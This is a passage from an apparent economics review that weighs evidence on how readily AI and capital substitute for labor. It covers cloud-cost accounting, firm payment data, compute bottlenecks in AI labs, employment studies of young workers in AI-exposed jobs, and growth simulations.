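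In a version with several kinds of capital, the price of technology had little effect on employment in these years. With output unchanged, a 10 percent fall in the price of information and communications technology reduced the use of labor by only about 0.2 percent, whereas a 10 percent rise in wages increased the use of the technology by 2.4 percent. The responses differ so much because the technology made up only about 4 percent of costs.

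Bontadini and colleagues also report Morishima elasticities, which measure how the ratio of two inputs changes when the price of one changes and firms adjust all their inputs. They do so because, with more than two inputs, an ordinary elasticity of substitution doesn't show whether spending on one input rises relative to spending on another. The Morishima elasticity between labor and information and communications technology is 0.59 when the price of the technology changes. A 10 percent fall in that price raises the amount of technology per worker by about 6 percent, so spending on technology falls relative to spending on labor. The elasticities for all other pairs of inputs are also below 1.

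These results support the idea of weak links, but the data stop in 2019, before firms could buy anything like current AI systems. Bontadini and colleagues also exclude the information and communication industry, because substitution there may follow a different pattern. Excluding it makes the estimates more representative of other industries, but leaves out the industry that produces software and was among the first to use AI.

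### Why cloud services hide AI capital

Even with newer data, the usual methods would miss much of firms' use of AI. Suppose a law firm has $1 million of value added, pays $600,000 of it in wages and owns an AI server that earns $100,000. Its AI income is about 17 cents per dollar of labor income. If it instead rents the same computing power from a cloud company for $100,000, statisticians record the payment as a purchase, like electricity. The law firm's value added falls to $900,000 and its AI income to zero, although its lawyers work with the same AI as before. The $100,000 appears as the cloud company's income.

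The two entries roughly cancel out for the economy as a whole, but not in a comparison between industries, where law appears to use no AI capital and the technology industry appears to use a great deal. As AI becomes cheaper and law firms rent more of it, their measured AI income stays at zero, so a regression underestimates substitution. Bontadini and colleagues conclude that estimates of σ for the industries that use AI are biased downward.

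International accounting standards from 2025 solve only part of the problem. They treat some long-term contracts for dedicated cloud hardware as investment by the user, along with software licenses that last a year or more. Payments for each use of an AI model, the most common arrangement, still count as purchases, not investment. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that AI software and services, including the AI part of cloud computing, brought in about $72 billion worldwide in 2025.

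Bontadini and colleagues also find that the share of US business income that goes to software and software research has risen sharply since 2017, unlike the share that goes to computers in Jones and Tonetti's figures. Most of the increase took place within the software-producing industries. In the rest of the economy, the share that goes to digital capital rose only modestly, but the increase is noticeably larger once they add back what firms there pay for cloud services. This correction also counts ordinary data storage and computing, because the available data don't separate those from AI. Official figures therefore understate how far AI has spread, but the correction can't show by how much.

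A rising share isn't proof that σ is above 1 either, since it could also mean that AI has taken over new tasks.

### Payments to freelancers and AI companies

Firms' payment records avoid the problem of cloud services because they show payments to AI companies whether or not those payments count as investment. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses data from Ramp, whose corporate cards and invoice software handle spending for thousands of US businesses. The study compares payments to online freelance marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr, with payments to OpenAI and Anthropic.

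Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent, while the two AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the businesses that paid for freelancers in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on the marketplaces three years later. Businesses may have cut back on freelancers for other reasons and bought AI for different work, so these figures don't show that AI replaced the freelancers.

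Stevens therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over time between groups rather than their levels. All businesses gained access to ChatGPT in late 2022, but those that relied heavily on freelancers had more to gain from it. Stevens sorted businesses into four groups by the share of their spending that went to freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT, then compared the changes in each group. Anything that affected all businesses equally, such as a slowing economy, does not affect the comparison.

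By the third quarter of 2025, the most exposed group had cut the marketplaces' share of its spending by 15 percentage points relative to the least exposed group and raised the AI companies' share by 0.8 points. Stevens divides one effect by the other and reports that these businesses spent an extra $0.03 on AI for every $1 they stopped spending on freelancers. In the next most exposed group, the figure is $0.30, though that estimate is statistically significant only in the last quarter of the data.

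The tenfold gap between the two figures reflects how uncertain they are. The rounded effects for the most exposed group also imply about 5 cents, and the 20- to 25-fold saving Stevens mentions would correspond to 4 or 5 cents.

More importantly, some of the fall in freelance spending would probably have happened without AI. Businesses often hire freelancers for a single project. A group selected for spending heavily on freelancers in one quarter will include many businesses in the middle of a project, and their spending will drop when it ends. Stevens notes that the most exposed group spent more on freelancers in late 2021 than in the first half of 2022, which fits this concern. If AI caused only half of the 15-point fall, the same AI spending would have replaced half as much freelance work, and the ratio would double.

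The measure of AI costs is also incomplete. Stevens could not identify payments to Google, Microsoft or Meta for AI, and the data don't include the wages of employees who now do the freelancers' work with AI's help. An employee who spends an afternoon using a chatbot instead of hiring an illustrator may cost the business far more in wages than the chatbot subscription.

Even a perfectly measured ratio would not be an elasticity of substitution, because an elasticity compares a change in relative quantities with a change in relative prices. The ratio compares two amounts of money, and the study has no data on the price or quantity of work done by AI. Spending on the two AI companies also started from about zero, so a percentage change in it would mean little.

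Suppose AI does a freelancer's $1 task for 3 cents. In the task model, AI and the worker are perfect substitutes at that task, and the business saves 97 cents by switching. σ measures how many more tasks businesses would switch if AI became 10 percent cheaper, which can't be inferred from that saving. Businesses that switch all their illustrations at once and businesses that switch only a few could report the same ratio of AI cost to freelancer cost.

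The ratio is more useful as evidence on cost savings. In the simple task model used earlier to discuss Autor and Kausik's wage estimates, with capital fixed, automation raises average wages only if machines do the work for less than about a fifth of what workers cost. A machine cost of 3 cents per dollar of labor cost is well below that threshold, but 30 cents is above it.

Stevens is director of applied sciences at Ramp, and the data belong to the company, so other researchers can't check the results without its cooperation. Ramp's customers may also adopt new software earlier than other businesses. Stevens doesn't draw conclusions about total employment, since businesses that save on freelancers may hire other people.

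### Compute and researchers in AI laboratories

AI research is a small part of the economy, but substitution within it could affect how quickly AI improves everywhere else. Researchers need computing power, or compute, to test their ideas. If AI systems could do the researchers' work, progress might accelerate sharply, or a shortage of compute for experiments might limit it. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers.

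Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate it from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They have 27 observations, each for one laboratory in one year. Their basic equation is the one economists use for factories, with compute in place of machines:

ln(research compute per researcher) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

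The estimate is 2.58, which means that compute and researchers are strong gross substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then replace compute with the number of experiments a laboratory could run at close to the scale of its largest models, which is research compute divided by the compute used for training. They do this because, as AI models grow, experiments may also have to grow to teach researchers something useful about them. The estimated elasticity becomes −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and experiments work only in fixed proportions.

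The same history can produce both answers, as an example with invented, rounded numbers shows. Suppose compute becomes 10 times cheaper while wages stay the same, compute per researcher grows 300-fold, and a large training run comes to use 1,000 times as much compute. Compute per researcher has grown far more than its price has fallen, which implies a σ of about 2.5. But each large run now costs 100 times as much, and the number of such runs per researcher has fallen by only 70 percent, which implies a σ of about 0.26. Laboratories kept paying for large runs despite the hundredfold increase in cost, as they would if researchers couldn't do without them.

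Whitfill and Wu repeat both estimates with different data and methods.

| Version | σ between compute and researchers | σ between large experiments and researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 and later | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Only DeepMind, which has the best wage data | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Predicting relative prices from local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

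Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in all their checks. That is true of the right-hand column, where every value is close to zero or negative. But the last value in the left-hand column is below 1, so the finding that compute and researchers are gross substitutes depends on how one calculates the price of compute.

The right-hand column has a more basic weakness. Laboratories rarely publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assume it is always a third of training compute, based on a 2024 news report about OpenAI. This assumption makes the number of large experiments the same at every laboratory in every year. Research compute per researcher is then training compute divided by three times the number of staff. Because the regression also controls for training compute, it can only measure whether laboratories had fewer employees when wages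 were high relative to the price of compute. They didn't, so the estimate is close to zero. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this version could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed a lot.

The other data are also rough. Staff numbers include people who don't do research, many of the wages are estimates from job postings and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips some laboratories were using. They also treat all researchers as equally good. The study is a useful first attempt, but it doesn't even establish whether σ is above or below 1.

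### Why the answer matters for a software-driven acceleration

A software-driven acceleration would work as follows. AI systems find better algorithms, which allow the same chips to run more AI systems, which find better algorithms again. The number of chips stays fixed throughout. Whitfill and Wu describe the process with the equation

yearly improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F(compute, researchers)^λ

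where A is the quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant. F is a CES function with elasticity σ, and "researchers" includes AI systems that work as well as people. The exponent φ captures how past progress affects the search for new ideas. When it is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work. Growth in A then becomes explosive, in the sense that its growth rate rises without limit, under these conditions:

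| Elasticity between compute and researchers | Condition for explosive growth in A |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − compute's weight in F) × λ > 1 |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |

When σ is below 1, extra researchers eventually add nothing, because fixed compute caps F. Progress can then accelerate forever only if ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve. If that were true, a fixed team of human researchers could already produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. When σ is above 1, the condition for accelerating forever is much weaker, and they think the available evidence is consistent with it.

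A limit on F can still leave room for a large acceleration, so the table may make a low σ look more decisive than it is. If compute accounts for half of research costs, the ceiling formula from growth theory implies that unlimited AI researchers would raise F about 1.3-fold at σ = 0.3, twofold at 0.5, fivefold at 0.7 and roughly 500-fold at 0.9. For the next few years, the difference between 0.5 and 0.9 could therefore matter more than the difference between 0.9 and 1.1.

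The model also assumes that better algorithms help laboratories run more AI researchers but not more experiments. But if an algorithm halves the computing power that an AI model needs, laboratories can test twice as many versions of it on the same chips. When better algorithms (A) raise both inputs equally, the condition for explosive growth becomes φ + λ > 1 whatever the value of σ. Better algorithms would allow more useful experiments if laboratories could learn enough from AI models of a fixed size, but not if every useful experiment had to match the largest current models and laboratories kept making those larger. The elasticity therefore matters most if better algorithms do little to reduce the computing power that useful experiments need.

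### What Google DeepMind reported in late 2026

Whitfill and Wu's data end in 2024, before AI systems did much of the work in these laboratories. According to Decrypt's account of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code by October, yet the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its internal measure of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more compute and greater investment.

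About seven weeks later, the head of the laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and faster releases (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that AI systems now help design models, adjust their settings, generate training data and find errors. Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people.

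The two accounts could both be true. AI may have begun to help more during the autumn, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. The October findings are based on measurements of capability over time, so they are better evidence about the pace of research than a count of releases or a general remark in an interview.

A large increase in AI-written code without faster progress is what one would expect if compute and researchers were gross complements and compute was scarce. The credit given to additional compute also fits that explanation. But about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to guide them or contribute, so the scarce input may have been people's attention instead. Progress could also have stayed steady because ideas were becoming harder to find and AI's help only offset that difficulty. Researchers would need to know how much compute,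 human time and AI work went into each project to tell these explanations apart, and laboratories don't publish those figures.

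## Employment and hiring where AI is in use

Several groups of researchers have searched more than three years of employment records since ChatGPT's release for signs that AI is displacing workers. Changes in employment depend on both σ and how much more customers buy when a product becomes cheaper.

### How cheaper machines change employment

Suppose machines account for 30 percent of an industry's costs and become 10 percent cheaper, which lowers total costs by 3 percent. Employers replace some workers with machines, and this reduces employment by σ times 3 percent. If they pass the savings on, customers buy more, and this raises employment by 3 percent times the elasticity of demand. With wages unchanged, the two effects combine into one rule:

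change in employment = machines' share of costs × (σ − elasticity of demand) × change in the price of machines

All changes are in percent, and σ is the elasticity between machines and labor.

| σ | Elasticity of demand | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | −1.5% |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | +2.1% |
| 2 | 1 | −3.0% |
| 2 | 3.5 | +4.5% |

Jobs can therefore disappear when σ is below 1 and increase when it is above 1. The last two rows could describe the same machine, first at one plant that wins customers from its competitors and then across a whole industry. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues add that customers may spend their savings on other products, which creates jobs in other industries.

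The rule accounts for falls in AI's price but not for its growing ability to do new tasks. It implies that price falls alone should have had little effect on employment so far. If AI makes up 1 percent of an industry's costs and becomes 40 percent cheaper, employment falls by only 0.4 percent when σ = 2 and the demand elasticity is 1.

### Task losses and firm growth before generative AI

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, estimated both effects for AI that firms used between 2010 and 2023. They searched online résumés for employees who build AI applications at each firm, used language models to extract what those applications do, and matched the applications to the tasks of the firm's other occupations.

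Successful firms may both adopt more AI and hire more people, so simply comparing firms that use more AI with those that use less would be misleading. Hampole and colleagues therefore looked at the universities from which each firm had traditionally hired. If those universities began to produce more AI graduates, AI became cheaper for the firm for reasons unrelated to its own prospects.

In the study, an occupation's share of the firm's jobs changed with two features of its exposure to AI. When the average exposure of its tasks was one standard deviation higher, its share fell by about 14.5 percent over five years. When the exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated in a few tasks, its share rose by about 7.5 percent. For example, a customer service chatbot affects most of what an agent does, whereas software that files expense reports removes one chore and leaves more time for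 the rest of the job.

Firms that adopted AI grew faster. Within firms, highly paid occupations, which were the most exposed to AI, shrank by about 3 percent relative to the least exposed. But because highly paid occupations are more common at the faster-growing firms, their share of total employment rose slightly. Business, financial and engineering occupations still lost nearly 2 percent of their employment share over five years.

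Strong substitution within tasks therefore had little effect on total employment in exposed jobs. But AI-adopting firms may have grown partly by taking business from their competitors, in which case they would grow less if every firm adopted AI. The data also end just as generative AI was beginning to spread.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence on generative AI comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at US firms that used the payroll company ADP from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by how far language models could automate their tasks.

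Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups. A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent.

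Employers reduced hiring but not retention. Young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI left or lost their jobs less often than before, and the rate fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed occupations. Base pay hardly differed between the groups, though the data exclude bonuses and shares.

Records of conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude link the gap more directly to substitution. Young workers fared worse in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, but not in those where people mostly work through tasks with it. In occupations where handing over whole tasks was one standard deviation more common, young workers' employment grew about 10 percentage points less.

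Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, and they test several other explanations:

- **Interest rates.** The Federal Reserve began raising rates eight months before ChatGPT's release. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates leaves the estimate unchanged, but the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods.
- **The pandemic.** Exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed ones by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The end of the pandemic boom can explain the first 13 points of that loss but not the other 17.
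- **Education.** Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 to 9 points, and in a second sample from 19 to 6. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, this adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. If graduates faced other problems, the smaller figures are closer to the truth.

Remote work is another possible cause, because many jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) notes that when Lambert and Schindler included both factors in their study of hiring, the AI effect shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero. In the ADP data, the AI effect remains after a similar adjustment. The two studies use different data, and neither settles whether remote work is the cause.

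The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 2022 to 2024 was 2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP data. The two sources agree in professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 21 and 23 points, and differ mainly in education, health and public administration. Earlier versions of the ADP study emphasized within-firm comparisons, which gave declines of 13 and then 16 percent. Those estimates were sensitive to how the researchers processed the data, and the new 19 percent figure doesn't remove the effects of other problems affecting firms.

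Two other sources partly support the pattern. A US Census Bureau working paper by Tucker (2026), *You're (not) Hired*, uses government records by industry and state. According to the news site Silicon Canals, the paper found that early-career employment in the most exposed groups was 12 percent lower ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because hiring fell. In Germany, the ifo Institute's *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) finds that employment is falling among career starters in exposed occupations but stable overall.

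Unemployment data show no such effect. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in US household survey data for June to August 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. This held even when the measure included graduates who wanted a job but did not meet the official definition of unemployment. Graduates who can't find work in exposed occupations may be taking other jobs, which would reconcile the two findings. The household survey is also much smaller, so it could miss a moderate effect.

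Gan also raises a doubt about timing. He scored 19,265 tasks by whether they involve producing a first version of something or judging whether it is right. White-collar occupations that involve more producing of first versions grew more slowly in every period since 2012, and the pattern did not change after 2022. So at least some of the weakness in jobs that AI seems suited to do began before the technology.

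### Firms that adopted AI

An occupation can be highly exposed to AI at a firm that doesn't use it. Comparing firms that use AI with other firms avoids this problem, but the results conflict.

Gan summarizes a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger of about 65 million US workers. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into its work. Within six quarters of early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell by about 9 percent relative to other firms, again because of slower hiring. The trend in senior employment did not change.

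*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) uses 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. It compares foreign affiliates of companies that adopt AI with similar affiliates of other companies, which makes it less likely that local conditions drove adoption. Junior workers' share of employment fell, mostly because senior employment grew. According to Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026), senior employment at adopting companies rose by 6.7 percent over five years while junior employment fell by 3 percent. A falling junior share is therefore weak evidence of displacement unless the number of junior jobs also falls.

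Two studies of Denmark conflict more directly with these findings. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to employment records through December 2024. They found no effect on earnings or hours and ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent, both for workers who used chatbots and for workplaces that adopted them. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reports the same result for early-career jobs. Most users who saved time spent it on other parts of their job, as expected if AI affected only some of their tasks.

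In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) studied Danish firms that first reported using AI in 2023. They estimated each firm's employment trend from 2021 and 2022, then measured how far employment later departed from it. Relative to firms without AI, employment at adopters was 6 percent below trend after two years and 11 percent below by late 2025. The entire gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time employees and reflected lower hiring. It was larger in occupations exposed to AI (25 percent) than in others (7 percent).

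Bonin and colleagues have almost a year more data, but this explains only part of the disagreement, because their gap was already about 6 percent around the time Humlum and Vestergaard's records end. A weak point in their method is that it extends an earlier growth trend. If small firms that adopted AI had grown unusually fast in 2021 and 2022, this would make the benchmark for later years too high, and the shortfall would widen steadily even if AI had no effect. The gap they report does widen roughly steadily, but this kind of error would not easily explain why the decline was so much larger in exposed occupations.

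*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) found the opposite for the United States. The study linked payments to AI companies with online career profiles for 21,559 firms. Among firms that adopted AI, the third that spent the most on it per employee increased employment by about 10 percent over two years, and entry-level employment by 12 percent, compared with firms that adopted later. Other adopters showed no clear change.

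As in Stevens's study of freelancers, the data come from companies with a business interest in the subject. Two of the researchers work at Ramp, the payments company, and the third works at Revelio Labs, which sells the workforce data.

Kharazian and colleagues identify high-spending firms by dividing AI spending in the first three months after adoption by the number of employees before adoption. A firm that hires quickly in those months needs more AI subscriptions, so rapid growth can itself put a firm in the high-spending group. The researchers acknowledge that adopters were already larger, more technical and faster-growing.

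| Study | Place | Junior employment at adopters | Total employment at adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger | US | About 9% lower | Senior jobs unchanged |
| Chandar and Klein Teeselink | 41 countries | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Denmark | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Bonin and colleagues | Denmark | Sharper fall among young graduates | 11% below trend |
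| Kharazian and colleagues | US | 12% higher (heaviest spenders) | 10% higher (heaviest spenders) |

The firms differ, and so do the results. A small company that buys AI to avoid recruiting would show AI use alongside less hiring, while a software company that buys it while expanding would show the opposite, even if both had the same σ. In each case the firm's plans affect both AI use and hiring, so neither comparison isolates the effect of AI.

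### What managers report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment over the previous three years. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and to cut employment by 0.7 percent. Employment falls in this forecast because output grows less than productivity. If the executives had expected the same productivity gain but a 2 percent rise in output, their forecast would have implied job growth.

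The US Census Bureau asked about AI in a nationally representative survey between November 2025 and January 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function, and that these firms employed 32 percent of workers. Most of these firms (66 percent) used it to assist people with tasks, and only 2 percent reported cutting employment.

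The two surveys give very different rates of AI use, partly because the Census survey gives a small shop the same weight as a large company. In both, few managers report that AI has reduced employment. But managers may not count a job they never advertised as a reduction, and reduced hiring is the main change in the payroll studies. Bonney and colleagues also find that employment declined more at firms that used AI in more business functions or invested more in it for their operations, so the few reported cuts may understate the effect.

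A November estimate suggests that the total reduction in hiring may be large. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer US white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The study attributes the shortfall to employers hiring fewer people and names AI as a possible cause. The estimate depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing at its pre-pandemic rate, but higher interest rates alone could have slowed that growth.

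### Why employment data don't reveal σ

Even a perfectly measured effect on employment would not be enough to calculate σ. If a 10 percent fall in the price of machines cut employment by 1.5 percent in the industry described earlier, σ would exceed the elasticity of demand by 0.5. σ could then be 0.8 with a demand elasticity of 0.3, or 2 with a demand elasticity of 1.5. None of these studies measures how customers respond to lower prices. Gan notes that his own estimates similarly combine substitution with changes in output, in the supply of workers and in the tasks that each occupation performs.

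The studies also don't measure how hiring responds to the price of AI. AI is still a small part of most firms' costs, so falling prices alone probably explain little of the 19 percent gap for young workers. If AI caused most of that gap, it probably did so by becoming able to do new tasks, which an elasticity doesn't measure.

Firms can also change the jobs they advertise and the tasks within them. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used language models to judge how many of the tasks in 9.4 million US job postings could be done faster with AI. Starting in the third quarter of 2023, postings contained less of this work. About 52 percent of the decline came from firms advertising different jobs, and 39 percent from different tasks within similar jobs. A fixed exposure score for each occupation would not capture the second change, although it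 is also a form of substitution.

Workers who don't get one job often take another. The 19 percent figure assumes that employment in less exposed occupations would have grown by 10 percent without AI, but some of that growth may be young people who would otherwise have worked in exposed occupations. Of every 100 young workers in the ADP sample in November 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed groups and 43 were in the rest. By June 2026, there were about 51 in the exposed groups and 47 in the rest, or 98 in total. If AI didn't change that total, and employment would otherwise have changed by the same percentage in both, there would have been 56 in the exposed groups and 42 in the rest without AI. AI would then have reduced young workers' employment in exposed occupations by 9 percent instead of 19.

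## Simulations that turn elasticities into forecasts

Employment records cover only a few years, so economists who want to look further ahead use simulations, which combine a value for σ with an assumption about how quickly machines take over tasks. Jones and Tonetti base the pace of automation on US history and, in the March 2026 version of their paper, set the cross-task elasticity at 0.3. In their simulations, growth speeds up only slightly by 2075 if AI continues past trends, but explodes around 2060 if the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry.

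### Splitting past growth between people and machines

The historical half of the paper concerns total factor productivity (output per unit of capital and labor combined), which grew by 1.2 percent a year in US private business between 1950 and 2023. If σ is 0.3, the productivity of capital (B) fell by 1.0 percent a year and that of labor (A) rose by 2.3 percent. Weighted by income shares of 35 and 65 percent, these rates average roughly 1.2 percent.

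Jones and Tonetti then explain the rise in A, part of which comes from workers moving out of automated tasks and into the remaining ones:

growth of A = improvement of people + other productivity growth + automation rate / (1 − σ)

The automation rate is the percentage of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. The improvement of people is how much better they become at a given task, not counting gains from education, which the official figures already exclude.

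With an automation rate of 1.7 percent, the last term is 2.4 percent a year, slightly more than the rise in A. People and all other sources together therefore contribute −0.1 percent. Machines must then account for the growth in total productivity, and Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

Replacing a worker with a machine does not immediately raise productivity, because a firm switches when the two cost the same. Productivity rises later because the machine keeps improving, while a person in the same job would not have improved.

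This calculation requires an assumption about which tasks machines take over first, and Jones and Tonetti assume that newly automated tasks use at least as much labor as the average task people still do. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is hard for people is often easy for machines, and the reverse. Long calculations took clerks many hours but were easy to automate, while walking is easy for people but hard for robots. If machines instead took over tasks that needed little labor, automation would explain less of the rise in A. Jones and Tonetti leave testing this assumption to later research.

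### Measuring automation with a chatbot

No statistical agency records what share of tasks machines perform. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to estimate this share from the literature on each industry, but instead used OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes reports. They asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector that people could do in principle and that had to be done in 1950 as well as today. They then asked what fraction of each task machines did at various dates, and averaged the answers with equal weights.

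In private business, the estimated share of tasks that were automated rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. People's share therefore fell from 67 to 19 percent, or by about 1.7 percent a year.

These percentages are hard to verify. They depend on how finely the list divides the work, since "welding" could be one task or five. The list also leaves out work that did not exist in 1950, such as maintaining websites. Jones and Tonetti treat such work as a new way of doing an old task, but if it is a new task for people, the automated share is too high. In their January 2026 draft, they call the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in the results and plan to repeat the queries many times to obtain a margin of error.

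### Freezing automation in 1950

To measure how much automation mattered, Jones and Tonetti ask what would have happened if machines had improved as they did but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. The output of the tasks machines already did would have become very cheap, and capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero. Further improvements in machines would then have added little to output. Private business would have lost at least 1.0 of its 1.2 percentage points of yearly productivity growth, or 87 percent.

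The calculation assumes that engineers would have improved machines just as quickly even if the machines could not be put to new uses. It therefore describes past growth and does not predict what a ban on automation would have done.

The loss depends heavily on σ. For the last four sectors in the table, automation stops in 1987 instead of 1950.

| Share of productivity growth lost (at least) | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
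|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 57% | 87% | 134% |
| Agriculture | 22% | 28% | 39% |
| Motor vehicles | 48% | 57% | 74% |
| Software | 25% | 50% | 95% |
| Retail trade | 37% | 50% | 73% |
| Computers | 14% | 20% | 30% |

A loss above 100 percent means that productivity would have fallen. Automation matters more when tasks are easier to substitute because a higher σ makes the automation term in the equation for A larger, which leaves less growth to attribute to people and other sources. At σ = 0.5, that remainder is −0.9 percent a year. In the January draft, at σ = 0.75, it is −4.3 percent, which would mean that people had become far worse at their jobs or that other sources of productivity had collapsed. If the chatbot's automation rate is right, these results therefore point to a low σ.

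But the automation rate the chatbot reported may be wrong. If the true rate was half as high, people and other sources improved by up to 1.1 percent a year, and the minimum advantage of machines falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The March version gives no figure for lost growth in that case, but the same formula then gives a minimum loss of less than 5 percent. The 87 percent result therefore depends at least as much on the chatbot's answers as on σ.

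### Two simulated futures

To make their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Firms spend a fixed share of output on it, and the resulting ideas improve machines quickly and people slowly. As machines improve, they become the cheaper choice for more tasks, including research tasks. This raises output, which pays for more research. But new ideas become harder to find, so research spending has to grow by 3 percent a year for the stock of ideas to grow by 1 percent.

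No one can tell from history whether machines will ever do the last few tasks, so each simulation has three variants. In one, machines eventually do every task. In another, people keep 3 percent of tasks forever. In the baseline, which falls between these two, people's share of tasks shrinks toward zero but never reaches it.

The two scenarios differ in how much faster machines improve than people. The slower one uses the 3.6 percentage points a year estimated for private business, and the faster one uses the 9.5 points estimated for the computer industry.

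| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | About 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person compared with steady 2 percent growth | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| Long run, in the baseline variant | Growth of 19% a year | Infinite income before 2060 |

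In the slower scenario, the three variants look the same for about 75 years, so whether machines can eventually do everything has almost no effect on this century's growth. In the faster scenario, it matters within a few decades, because growth slows again if some essential tasks always need people.

The simulation puts the explosion in 2060, but it starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the historical rate, and actual US growth didn't double that year. The result makes more sense as an explosion about 40 years after the economy starts to behave like the computer industry.

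Part of the small acceleration in the slower future may also come from an assumption unrelated to AI, not from faster automation. The model matches past data only if "other" productivity growth is −0.6 percent a year, and Jones and Tonetti let this drag fade slowly to zero. Removing it entirely would add 0.6 points to annual growth, slightly more than the whole rise from 2.0 to 2.5 percent. They don't say how much of the drag is left by 2075, so its contribution to the acceleration is unclear.

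### How the results changed between drafts

The paper is unfinished, and its numbers have changed several times in 2026. Slides that Jones presented in May give newer simulation results. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about a later talk and draft, reports an elasticity of 0.2.

| Version | Cross-task elasticity | Income above trend in 2060, slower future | Fastest future |
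|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 0.5 | 19% | Explosion after more than a century |
| March 2026 | 0.3 | 13% | Growth of nearly 10% by 2040, explosion before 2060 |
| May to July 2026 | 0.2 | 15% | Growth of 13% by 2040 |

The January draft had no computer-industry scenario. Its most optimistic case assumed a one-time 25 percent increase in research productivity, which raised income 22 percent above trend by 2040, compared with 4 percent without that increase.

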